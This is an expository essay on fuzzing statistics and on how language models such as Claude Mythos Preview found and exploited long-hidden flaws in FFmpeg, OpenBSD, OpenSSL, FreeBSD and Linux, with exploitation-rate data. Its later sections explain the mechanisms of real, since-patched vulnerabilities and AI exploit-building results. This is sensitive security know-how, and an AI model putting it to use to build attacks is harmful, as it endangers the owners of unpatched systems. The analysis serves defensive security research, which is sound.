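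Böhme and Falk imagine a company that runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more. They put the chance that an attacker with five million machines would find even one at about 15% or less. The 15% estimate looks too low if bugs keep appearing at the same pace, since five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

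All of this assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, one of Redqueen's developers, replied to Böhme and Falk that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that better feedback or better ways of changing inputs can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. If a new method raised the p of the sixth flaw in the table from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, that flaw would be as easy to find as the first.

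Böhme and Falk note that a fuzzer finds most of the vulnerabilities in a previously unfuzzed program with relatively few resources. The rules of a new task for an AI agent may resemble such a program, since nobody has yet found and removed their common loopholes.

### Defects that appear once in 5,000 years

Edward Adams of IBM had collected evidence on rare flaws decades earlier. According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, Adams analyzed design errors that IBM's customers reported from 1975 through 1980. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce the figures for nine of IBM's most widely used products:

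| Average time between failures | Share of defects | Share of failures that a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The times refer to years of use, so if 5,000 customers run a product for a year, a defect from the rarest group will cause about one failure among them, which is how IBM could learn of it. The rarest group made up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the defects in every product. The data exclude defects too rare for any customer to encounter, so the true share of very rare defects was probably higher.

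The two most troublesome groups of defects make up only 1.4% of the total but cause 53.7% of the failures. Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should imitate ordinary use, because such tests tend to find the most frequent failures first. This is good advice for reliability but helps less with security, because an attacker deliberately tries inputs that ordinary users never would.

Adams's defects do not fit the exponential law well, because rare defects are much more numerous than common ones. If each defect caused failures at random at its average rate, one installation would encounter 0.8% of the defects within a year, 4.6% within ten years, 19% within 100 years and 55% within 1,000. Each tenfold increase in use reveals more defects than the previous one did. The wait for each new defect still grows, but not exponentially over this range.

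Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) gives a similar example from testing a command-and-control system. The first 40 failures took 6,380 units of running time and the first 130 took 74,364, so nearly twelve times as much testing found just over three times as many failures. Over the same period, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers tend to find first the faults that cause the most failures, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing each one improves the program less.

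Böhme and Falk's law is therefore best read as a description of two fuzzers on one collection of programs. The tendency for each new flaw to take more searching than the last is more general. It follows from the formula for S(n) whatever the probabilities are, because common flaws tend to turn up first.

The number of flaws can also grow. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures to mistakes people made while trying to fix earlier ones.

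### Estimating what a search has missed

Before stopping a search, a tester would like to know the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input would reveal a new flaw. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as a problem from ecology, where researchers use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species they have not seen. In software, a "species" can be a flaw, a branch or a path through the program.

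The classic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n trials have produced f1 species exactly once each, the chance that the next trial produces a new species is about

f1 / n

Suppose a blind fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 30 of the paths it reached were each taken by only one input. Then the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 30 in a million.

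The estimate follows from two probabilities. Trial n discovers species i if the first n − 1 trials miss it and trial n hits it, which has probability p_i(1 − p_i)^(n − 1). The probability of hitting species i exactly once in n trials is n times as large, because the single hit could come in any of the n trials. Summing both probabilities over all species shows that the expected number of species seen exactly once is n times the chance that trial n makes a discovery. Dividing that expected number by n therefore gives the chance of a discovery on trial n, which is almost the same as the chance on the next trial.

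The estimate gives a probability, not a number of flaws. A chance of 30 in a million could come from 30 unseen paths with a probability of one in a million each, or from 30,000 with a probability of one in a billion each. A very large number of flaws can therefore remain even when the residual risk is low, provided that each is rare enough.

A tester who has found no flaws can count paths instead. If every undiscovered flaw lies on an unseen path, the chance of hitting a flaw cannot exceed the chance of reaching a new path. This condition often fails. Many of the compiler bugs that Csmith triggered, for example, were in code that existing tests had already run.

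Coverage-guided fuzzing also violates the Good–Turing estimate's assumption that every input comes from the same distribution, because the fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it stores a new input. Suppose AFL has run a million inputs and reached every known path many times, and then one input passes a file-header check for the first time. The estimated chance of another discovery is now one in a million. But if AFL then makes variants of that input and one in 1,000 reaches new code, the estimate is 1,000 times too low.

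*STADS* shows this adaptive bias in the first 48 hours of an AFL run. The bias shrinks as discoveries become less frequent, because the fuzzer's queue then changes more slowly. The estimate is least reliable just after a breakthrough, when many more discoveries may soon follow. In 2021, Böhme and others studied how to estimate residual risk for coverage-guided fuzzers in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

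Researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) deals with estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach, which testers use to decide when to stop. It proposes checking the estimates on artificial programs for which the right answer is known, and seeing whether they stay the same when the unit of sampling changes, for instance when a batch of inputs counts as one sample.

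*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) describes a way to compare fuzzers without knowing how many bugs exist. It pools the bugs that all the fuzzers found and ranks each fuzzer by how far it falls short of the pool. Every fuzzer missed the bugs outside the pool, so those bugs do not distort the comparison. However, the pool does not show how many of them there are.

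### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security researchers have long argued about how many vulnerabilities remain, because the answer affects what defenders should do. If a program has few vulnerabilities, finding and fixing them leaves attackers with little to use. If the supply is practically endless, each fix makes hardly any difference, and defenders should concentrate on distributing patches quickly and limiting the damage from attacks.

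*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes two security writers who disagree. Dan Geer believes vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier considers them plentiful but uneven, so removing the many easy ones still greatly improves security. The answer may also depend on how much software one counts. Years of testing can leave few findable vulnerabilities in one important program, while the world's software grows faster than anyone can check it.

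Known defect rates give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Ladkin reports that good practice in the early 2000s left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and that one smart-card project achieved 0.04. At those rates, the 58 million lines in Böhme and Falk's OSS-Fuzz programs would contain between 2,300 and 58,000 defects. Not every defect is a vulnerability, and these rates include only defects that someone has noticed.

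Spring thinks measurements like these miss the point, because there will always be another vulnerability to find. The argument builds on Turing's proof that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Spring argues that a general method for identifying every vulnerable state of every program would also determine this, so no such method can exist.

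Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which real computers lack. Spring replies that a program connected to a network can read and write indefinitely, so the unlimited model fits it better. Checking every state of even an isolated program would be impossible. With 3.5 gigabytes of memory, it has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, while searching 10^77 possibilities is already hard enough to protect encrypted data. Even if proofs could reduce each kilobyte of memory to a single true-or-false statement, more than 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain.

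This argument shows that nobody can check every state of every program, but not that a particular program has many vulnerabilities, or even one. Turing proved that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to see that a program of ten instructions with no loops will. As with fuzzing, the number of possible states matters less than how many of them violate the security policy and how easily an attacker can reach them.

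Spring accepts that proofs can eliminate particular kinds of flaw, but leaves open the practical question of whether defenders can make the next vulnerability cost more to find than it is worth. Böhme and Falk's results suggest they can, as long as attackers use the same fuzzer as the defenders. An attacker with a better fuzzer may still find the next vulnerability cheaply.

### What rediscovery rates can show

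If a program has only a few vulnerabilities, people searching it separately should often find the same ones. Two studies from 2017 measured how often this happens.

CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* describes an analysis by RAND, a US think tank, of more than 200 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. Other people had found and disclosed 0.87% of a given stock of them after 90 days, about 5.7% after one year, and 40% after 14 years. At a constant rate of 5.7% a year, the total would have reached 56% by then.

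Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported in *Taking Stock* that 12.7% of a set of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities had more than one independent discoverer, above earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017.

The two headline figures measure different things. RAND tracked a secret stock of vulnerabilities and calculated how much of it became public in a year, while Herr and colleagues counted duplicate discoveries over several years. Neither method could detect cases where two groups found the same flaw and both kept it secret, which matter most to a government deciding whether to hoard vulnerabilities. Lillian Ablon, one of the RAND researchers, acknowledged this limit.

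RAND's data have other weaknesses. They came from an unnamed company in the zero-day business, and the company had an interest in showing that secret vulnerabilities stay secret. Between 20 and 30 flaws were missing because they were too sensitive to share, and RAND did not publish the remaining 207 for others to check. To estimate how often rivals find the same flaws, RAND assumed that these rivals resemble public researchers, an assumption it calls weak.

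Even an accurate rediscovery rate would not translate directly into a number of remaining flaws. Ecologists do make such a calculation for fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second sample. If the two samples contain a and b fish, and m fish are in both, the estimated population is

a × b / m

Suppose two researchers each find 100 flaws in a program, with ten in common. The second researcher has found 10% of the flaws the first one found. If the second researcher has also found 10% of all the flaws in the program, there are about 1,000 in total.

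This works only if both researchers sample the flaws in the same way. Suppose instead that the program has 190 flaws. One researcher fuzzes the code that reads files and finds all 100 flaws that this method can reach. The other studies how the program handles passwords and also finds all 100 flaws within reach, ten of which the first researcher found too. The overlap is again ten, so the formula again gives 1,000, even though the researchers have together found all 190 flaws.

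If two searchers sample alike and work independently, low overlap is strong evidence that many flaws remain. Both tend to find the easy flaws, which only increases the overlap. For the same reason, high overlap does not show that few flaws remain. If two blind fuzzers each ran 100,000 trials on the program with six flaws, each would find 2.74 flaws on average, with 2.41 in common. The formula would give a total of about three.

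Real searchers differ from this ideal. They use different tools and study different parts of a program, which lowers the overlap. They also read about the same new techniques and try them at the same time, which raises it. Patches lower it too, because nobody can rediscover a flaw in the current version of a program after the developers have removed it. Patching may partly explain why more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure.

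Spring rejects capture-recapture, the method used to estimate fish populations, for fuzzing because testers often cannot tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the results of two fuzzing runs are not statistically independent.

The low rates in both studies could therefore mean that a great many flaws remain, or that searchers rarely look in the same places. The second possibility also makes the exponential law less reassuring for defenders, because a search that samples differently may find flaws quickly even when another year of the same fuzzing would find almost nothing. Language models have done this in programs that had already been fuzzed for years.

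## Flaws that years of fuzzing missed

FFmpeg is a library that nearly every large video service uses to read and write video. Testers have fuzzed it so heavily that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had given to selected partners, had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

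Flaws survive this much testing for different reasons, and the reason determines whether more fuzzing would have helped.

### The line runs, but never in the state that breaks it

The FFmpeg flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. An H.264 frame consists of small square blocks, grouped into slices. Before the decoder smooths the edge between two blocks, it checks whether they belong to the same slice, using a table that holds a slice number for every position in the frame. Each table entry has 16 bits and can hold numbers up to 65,535, while the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and can go much higher. The programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice here".

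Real frames have a handful of slices, so the counter stays far below 65,535, the value that marks an empty position. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is also number 65,535. When the decoder checks for a neighboring block beyond the edge of the frame, it reads 65,535, treats the empty position as part of the same slice and writes outside its memory. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, trace the ambiguous number to 2003 and the vulnerability to a rewrite of the code in 2010. They think an attacker would struggle to use the vulnerability for more than crashing the program. FFmpeg's developers have fixed the flaw.

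Coverage feedback helps little with a flaw like this, because the same line runs whether the slice number is 3 or 65,535. AFL's counters treat every count from 128 upward alike, so they would not distinguish 20,000 slices from 200. Each slice also takes at least a few bytes, which makes the file much larger than the small inputs that keep fuzzers fast.

If five million runs without a failure had been independent tests, the 3/n rule would put the failure probability below about one in 1.7 million, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the kind of videos the testing tools generated, so someone who deliberately builds a frame with 65,536 slices can still trigger the flaw on the first try.

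### Several conditions have to hold together

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It affected TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data completely and in order. The receiving computer reports which stretches of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. When OpenBSD gets a new report, it deletes any gap that the report fills. If the report starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, OpenBSD also adds a new gap to the end of the list. When the list held only one gap, a report that both filled that gap and required a new one would crash the machine, because OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted.

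This looked impossible because the report had to start at or before the gap's first byte to delete the gap, but after the highest acknowledged byte, which comes later, to add another.

TCP labels bytes with 32-bit numbers that return to zero after about 4.3 billion, as a clock's hours return to one after twelve. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way around. On a clock, 9 is five hours before 2 and five hours after 4, so this rule puts it both before 2 and after 4, even though 2 comes before 4. When a receiver reported which bytes had arrived, OpenBSD checked that the reported range ended within the data it had sent, but not that it started there. A start value about halfway around the circle could therefore pass both the "before" and "after" tests, and an attacker could use one to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections. The developers have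 since patched the flaw.

Such a report would be very rare among random ones. The number of start values that pass both tests equals the distance between the two bounds. If that distance is 10,000 bytes and at most 10,000 end values are acceptable, a fuzzer that set up a connection with one gap and then picked both 32-bit numbers at random would crash OpenBSD at most once in about 180 billion tries. At 1,000 tries a second, that many tries would take almost six years. Coverage feedback would not shorten the search much, because ordinary traffic passes each test separately and so already runs both pieces of code.

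Even so, 180 billion tries would take about half an hour at the 10 trillion inputs a day that OSS-Fuzz processed in 2017, if anyone could test an operating system that fast. Brute force could have found the flaw, but only if someone had first built a test around those two numbers. It is unclear how much anyone had fuzzed this part of OpenBSD, so the 27 years the flaw went undetected are better evidence about human reviewers than about fuzzers.

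The image library libwebp is a clearer test of fuzzing, because OSS-Fuzz had covered the relevant code extensively. In September 2023, Apple and the research group Citizen Lab reported a libwebp flaw that attackers were already using. The flaw was in the decoder for lossless WebP images, which use short codes for common values to save space. The decoder builds five lookup tables for these codes in a block of memory large enough for any valid set of tables, but it wrote each table before it had finished checking that the table was valid.

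Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* explains that an image could overflow the block only if it contained four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth that was invalid in a very specific way. If a single bit was wrong at any stage, the decoder rejected the image and nothing overflowed. After the fix, Google released a fuzzer for just this part of the library. Isosceles ran it for a while, and it did not find the flaw either.

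Mozilla's Firefox bug report, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, records that the existing fuzzer detected the fault when an engineer gave it the malicious image, but had never generated such an image itself. The oracle worked, so the fuzzer missed the flaw only because the failure probability p was tiny. The engineer thought that poor sample files might also be to blame. Isosceles suspects that whoever discovered the flaw found it by reading the code, noticing that nothing checked the size of the tables, and persisting until they understood whether that was safe.

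### No harness reaches the code

A fuzzer tests software through a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the software. The fuzzer can find flaws only in code that the harness calls. Someone has to write a harness for each part of a library, and many parts never get one.

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In 2024, Google used a language model to write new harnesses for OpenSSL and other projects in OSS-Fuzz. The model drafted a harness, corrected it until it compiled, ran it, fixed obvious mistakes and sorted through the crashes. One of these harnesses exposed CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in some OpenSSL functions that let a program define its own elliptic curve, a mathematical object used in encryption. A certain kind of invalid definition could make these functions read or write outside their memory. Google believes the flaw had been there for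 about two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw as low severity. The usual elliptic-curve protocols cannot express the faulty definition, so few applications, if any, were vulnerable. This may also be why nobody had written a suitable harness, since testers have little reason to start with functions that hardly any program uses in this way.

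The new harnesses found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. They reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. A new harness also found a vulnerability in a function that an existing harness already fuzzed in cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, which is possible because the same function can behave differently under different settings.

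Harnesses also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain, a research team, audited 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz and submitted 53 corrections, 45 of which the projects merged or verified. Repairing one broken harness exposed a memory error that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. In 2026 the team also generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and reported 30 vulnerabilities within two weeks.

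A harness can miss a serious flaw even in code that appears well tested. Ormandy (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, found that Mozilla's encryption library NSS copied digital signatures into a 2,048-byte space without checking their length. The Wisconsin team had found the same mistake in tsort three decades earlier. It was dangerous in NSS because a long signature could overwrite the addresses of functions that the program was about to call. The flaw had been exploitable since 2012, even though NSS was one of the first projects that OSS-Fuzz tested and both Mozilla and the Chrome team had run their own fuzzers.

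Ormandy attributed the miss to how these fuzzers divided the work. One harness decoded random certificate data and threw the result away without using it to verify a signature. Others ran the verification code, but with certificates that the fuzzer could not change. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the harnesses in one report, so the faulty code looked thoroughly fuzzed although none of them could have produced a relevant input. The testers had also capped inputs at 10,000 bytes. Ormandy recommends raising the cap to about 16.8 million, although a few kilobytes were enough to trigger this flaw.

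Ormandy discovered the flaw with an experimental fuzzer that tracks which functions have called one another, but he saw no reason why a basic fuzzer could not have found it years earlier. Running the existing harnesses on a thousand times as many machines would not have helped.

### Searching by reading the code

Someone reading the FFmpeg decoder's code can notice that the table's entries have 16 bits while the slice counter has 32, and ask what happens when the counter reaches 65,535. They can test this with one specially built frame, even though a random frame would almost never have that many slices.

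Language models can now do this kind of search without much guidance. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and gave Mythos Preview a short instruction to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where necessary. If the test fails, the model revises the hypothesis. It finishes with either a bug report with a working demonstration or a statement that it found no bug.

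The researchers assigned each run a different file so that the runs wouldn't all find the same flaws. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5. The search began with the highest-rated files. A final run checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

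About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the TCP flaw. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities.

The model's hypotheses are often wrong, so it needs a reliable way to test them. For memory errors it can use AddressSanitizer, the same tool that fuzzers rely on. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude works best when it can check its own work with another tool. The team had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, search nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code, and it reported its first memory error after 20 minutes. They sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of which described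 real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues. Twenty-two were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity.

Some flaws seem easier to find if the searcher understands the purpose of the code. The Hacker News (2026) describes a memory error that Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. According to Anthropic, triggering the error requires a conceptual understanding of LZW, the compression method that GIF files use, because the program must take a particular series of branches. Coverage-guided fuzzers struggle to find such a series, even when they have reached each branch separately.

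### How many flaws remained

Results from 2026 show that heavily fuzzed programs still contained many flaws. In January, OpenSSL's developers announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all found by the company AISLE with an AI system (AISLE's account appears in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). Three had been in the code since 1998–2000, even though testers had fuzzed OpenSSL for millions of processor hours. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve as high severity.

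Carlini and colleagues ran a broader test on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. They gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it produced on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model each caused 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels. Mythos Preview caused 595, or about one for every twelve entry points. Some of these crashes may share a cause, so the number of separate flaws could be lower.

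Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for its search of open-source software. By November 2, its models had produced 37,966 candidates. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, counted before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%). Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, some without outside review, and knew of 629 that the projects had patched.

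Anthropic sends the findings it considers most severe for review first, so the 94% may not hold for the rest. The confirmed findings can include flaws that somebody else has already reported or that the developers do not intend to fix. The 680 projects include many that nobody has fuzzed heavily.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical of the findings. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 1,654 that Anthropic had marked as duplicates. Of the 442 with catalogue numbers, it knew of only two that attackers had used. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. These are fair objections to treating every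 finding as a danger, but they matter less to how many edge cases remain, since a bug that poses no security risk can still be unintended behavior.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 major organizations published. The total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cautions that part of the increase may come from more people looking for vulnerabilities.

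### What a quiet fuzzer leaves open

A long fuzzing run without failures is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. It bounds the probability of failure only for the inputs the fuzzer generates and the code its harness calls, and an attacker can try other inputs and target other code.

How rarely a search hits a flaw also depends on the searcher. Even in a test built around the OpenBSD flaw, at most one random pair of numbers in 180 billion would have triggered it. Mythos Preview found it within about 1,000 runs, which very roughly suggests a chance of one in 1,000 per run. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a run cost up to $20 on average and a random test costs almost nothing. A fuzzer aimed at those two numbers might even have been cheaper, but someone would first have had to suspect that they could cause trouble, which was the hard part of the discovery.

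Informed search also misses flaws. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. A May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 more in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. The second search may have covered more of the browser, but unless Firefox changed a great deal in two versions, most of the 271 flaws were already there when the first search ended.

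## From a crash to a usable exploit

Most of the flaws described so far were found because a program crashed. A crash can happen by accident, as when a zero disabled the USS Yorktown. Sometimes a crash is also all an attacker needs. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, let anyone shut down a machine over the network. But to read private data or take over a computer, an attacker has to construct an exploit that keeps the faulty program running and makes it do something specific.

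### Programming an unintended machine

Dullien explains this difference precisely in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). A program's designers have in mind an intended machine, which has a set of possible states and rules for how each input changes the state. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password, and gives out a secret only to someone who sends its password. The server's intended states are the possible lists of passwords and secrets.

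The computer's memory can also hold patterns that match no intended state and are not a normal step between two intended states. Dullien calls these *weird states*, and a vulnerability is a way to get the program into one. The program may then keep applying its usual rules to whatever is in memory. The programmers wrote those rules only for intended states, so each further input can change memory in ways nobody planned.

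An attacker can use these inputs like the instructions of a new computer, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*. Nobody designed the instructions, so the attacker has to work out what each one does. An exploit is a program for this machine, a series of inputs that breaks a security rule, such as the rule that nobody gets a secret without knowing or guessing its password.

Whether an exploit exists can depend on small details of the software. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and imagined an attacker who could change a single bit of memory. One version stores its entries as a linked list, in which each entry holds the location of the next. Changing one of these locations makes the server read an entry from the wrong starting point and treat a secret as a password. The attacker can then use ordinary requests to replace someone else's password with a predictable number and collect the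 secret.

The other version keeps its entries in a fixed table. Dullien proved that changing one bit there helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra requests would, which raises the chance of guessing a 32-bit password by at most about one in 430,000. The same memory error therefore breaks the security of one program but has almost no effect on the security of another that does the same job.

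Dullien expects harmless flaws to be rare in complex software if attackers have enough time to prepare. Large parts of the security community were convinced that certain flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache were useless to attackers, but were later proved wrong.

### How much a crash leaves to be done

Claude Mythos Preview, the language model that found the OpenBSD flaw, also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Carlini and colleagues explain that a file-sharing service copied part of a message into a space with room for 96 bytes but accepted up to 400. Once a message reaches this code, any part longer than 96 bytes overflows the space, whatever it contains. Taking over the server required much more than an overflow. The model put together a sequence of more than 1,000 bytes, which it had to split across six messages because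 only 200 bytes would fit at a time. Even so, the attack was easier than usual because two common defenses did not protect this code.

Random search would almost certainly not produce such a sequence. If 1,000 bytes all had to have exact values, the chance would be about one in 10^2,408. Many other sequences would also work, but even with 10^2,000 of them, the chance would be about one in 10^408.

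Fuzzers also reveal little about what could happen after a crash. In 2024 the fuzzer Syzkaller reported that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was reading memory it should not. The kernel then wrote to the same wrong place, which let an attacker change individual bits of its memory. But the sanitizer flagged only the first bad access, so the report made the flaw look less serious than it was. Mythos Preview later turned the flaw into a working exploit, although the attack needed a permission that most well-protected machines do not grant.

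Carlini and colleagues' test on about 7,000 entry points also shows how much rarer control was than crashes. Its five levels run from a basic crash to full control over which instructions the program runs next:

| Worst result | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Level 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |

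Mythos Preview gained full control at about one entry point in 700 and caused about 60 low-level crashes for each of these successes. Crash counts alone would have understated the difference between the models, because Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many low-level crashes as each earlier model but was the only one to gain full control of anything. The flaws behind the low-level crashes were not necessarily harmless, since a second run at the same entry point might have gone further.

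Layers of defense can keep an attacker from exploiting even a serious flaw. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. When it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. For example, one flaw might let an attacker overwrite memory, but Linux places its code and data at random locations, so the attacker doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that reveals those locations makes the first one useful. Judging each flaw separately can therefore underestimate the danger.

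### How many published flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%. Across all software, VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those used by attackers, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

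The two rates measure different things. The 1.3% is a share of the AI-assisted discoveries, many of them recent. The 1.4% is the ratio of new entries on VulnCheck's list to newly published vulnerabilities, and 148 of the 495 entries were vulnerabilities that had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack. The rate for AI-assisted discoveries is also based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

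Google's threat researchers reported a much lower figure in the autumn. They saw attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The number of exploited vulnerabilities still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The rate stayed low partly because monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August.

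### Why the rates are so low

Many flaws are of little use to an attacker. Google rated 39% of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably found as low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Half of the AI discoveries could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks these differences arise largely because researchers point AI agents at sensitive software, so they don't show that AI is naturally better at finding dangerous flaws.

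Developers also fix many flaws before attackers exploit them. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that most of the vulnerabilities Google fixed in a recent Chrome update were reported internally. But a fix protects only people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to study fixes and build exploits for unpatched machines.

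Attackers do not need many flaws, because one good exploit can work against thousands of machines. After an AI agent found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. The supply of flaws also does not seem to limit attackers. According to VulnCheck, about 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025, although the number of published vulnerabilities had risen by 45% in six months.

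Finally, many attacks go unnoticed or unreported. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on these decoys. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities included only 12 of those 61. Estimates of how fast attackers move also differ. In VulnCheck's data, 39% of the exploited vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of publication. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

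For these reasons, the rates do not measure the share of flaws an attacker could exploit, which can be much higher. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to pick the promising ones. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half, so at least a fifth of the original 100 were exploitable. These were all memory errors in a single program, so the result may not hold for other kinds of flaw.

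Fuzzing shows that a search using little compute can push software into states its designers did not intend. Getting from such a state to a disaster, or to a particular result somebody wants, is a separate step that can be much harder, so fuzzing does not show that those outcomes are equally easy to reach.

Some flaws don't require that step, because the unintended behavior is already what an attacker wants. For example, Mythos Preview found web application flaws that let a stranger become an administrator. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money, can have similar flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos Preview exploited all 12 vulnerable contracts and took $35 million in simulated money. Real attackers had already exploited all of these contracts, so the test does not show how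 common such flaws are.

### How skill narrows the gap

Some of the clearest evidence on skill comes from ExploitGym, which tests the step after fuzzing. It gives a model one of 898 known flaws, an input that triggers it, and two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Cheng and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded with 15 of the flaws (1.7%) and Mythos Preview with 157 (17%). Both models had the same flaws and inputs, so the difference came from their ability to turn them into exploits.

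Mythos Preview gained control in 69 further tasks by exploiting a different flaw from the one it had been given, and Opus 4.6 did so in 21. Anyone who estimated the danger from the original flaws alone would have missed these cases.

The main results in *ExploitGym* (Wang, 2026) come from programs with some defenses switched off. The paper reports that success was still "non-trivial" with widely used defenses on.

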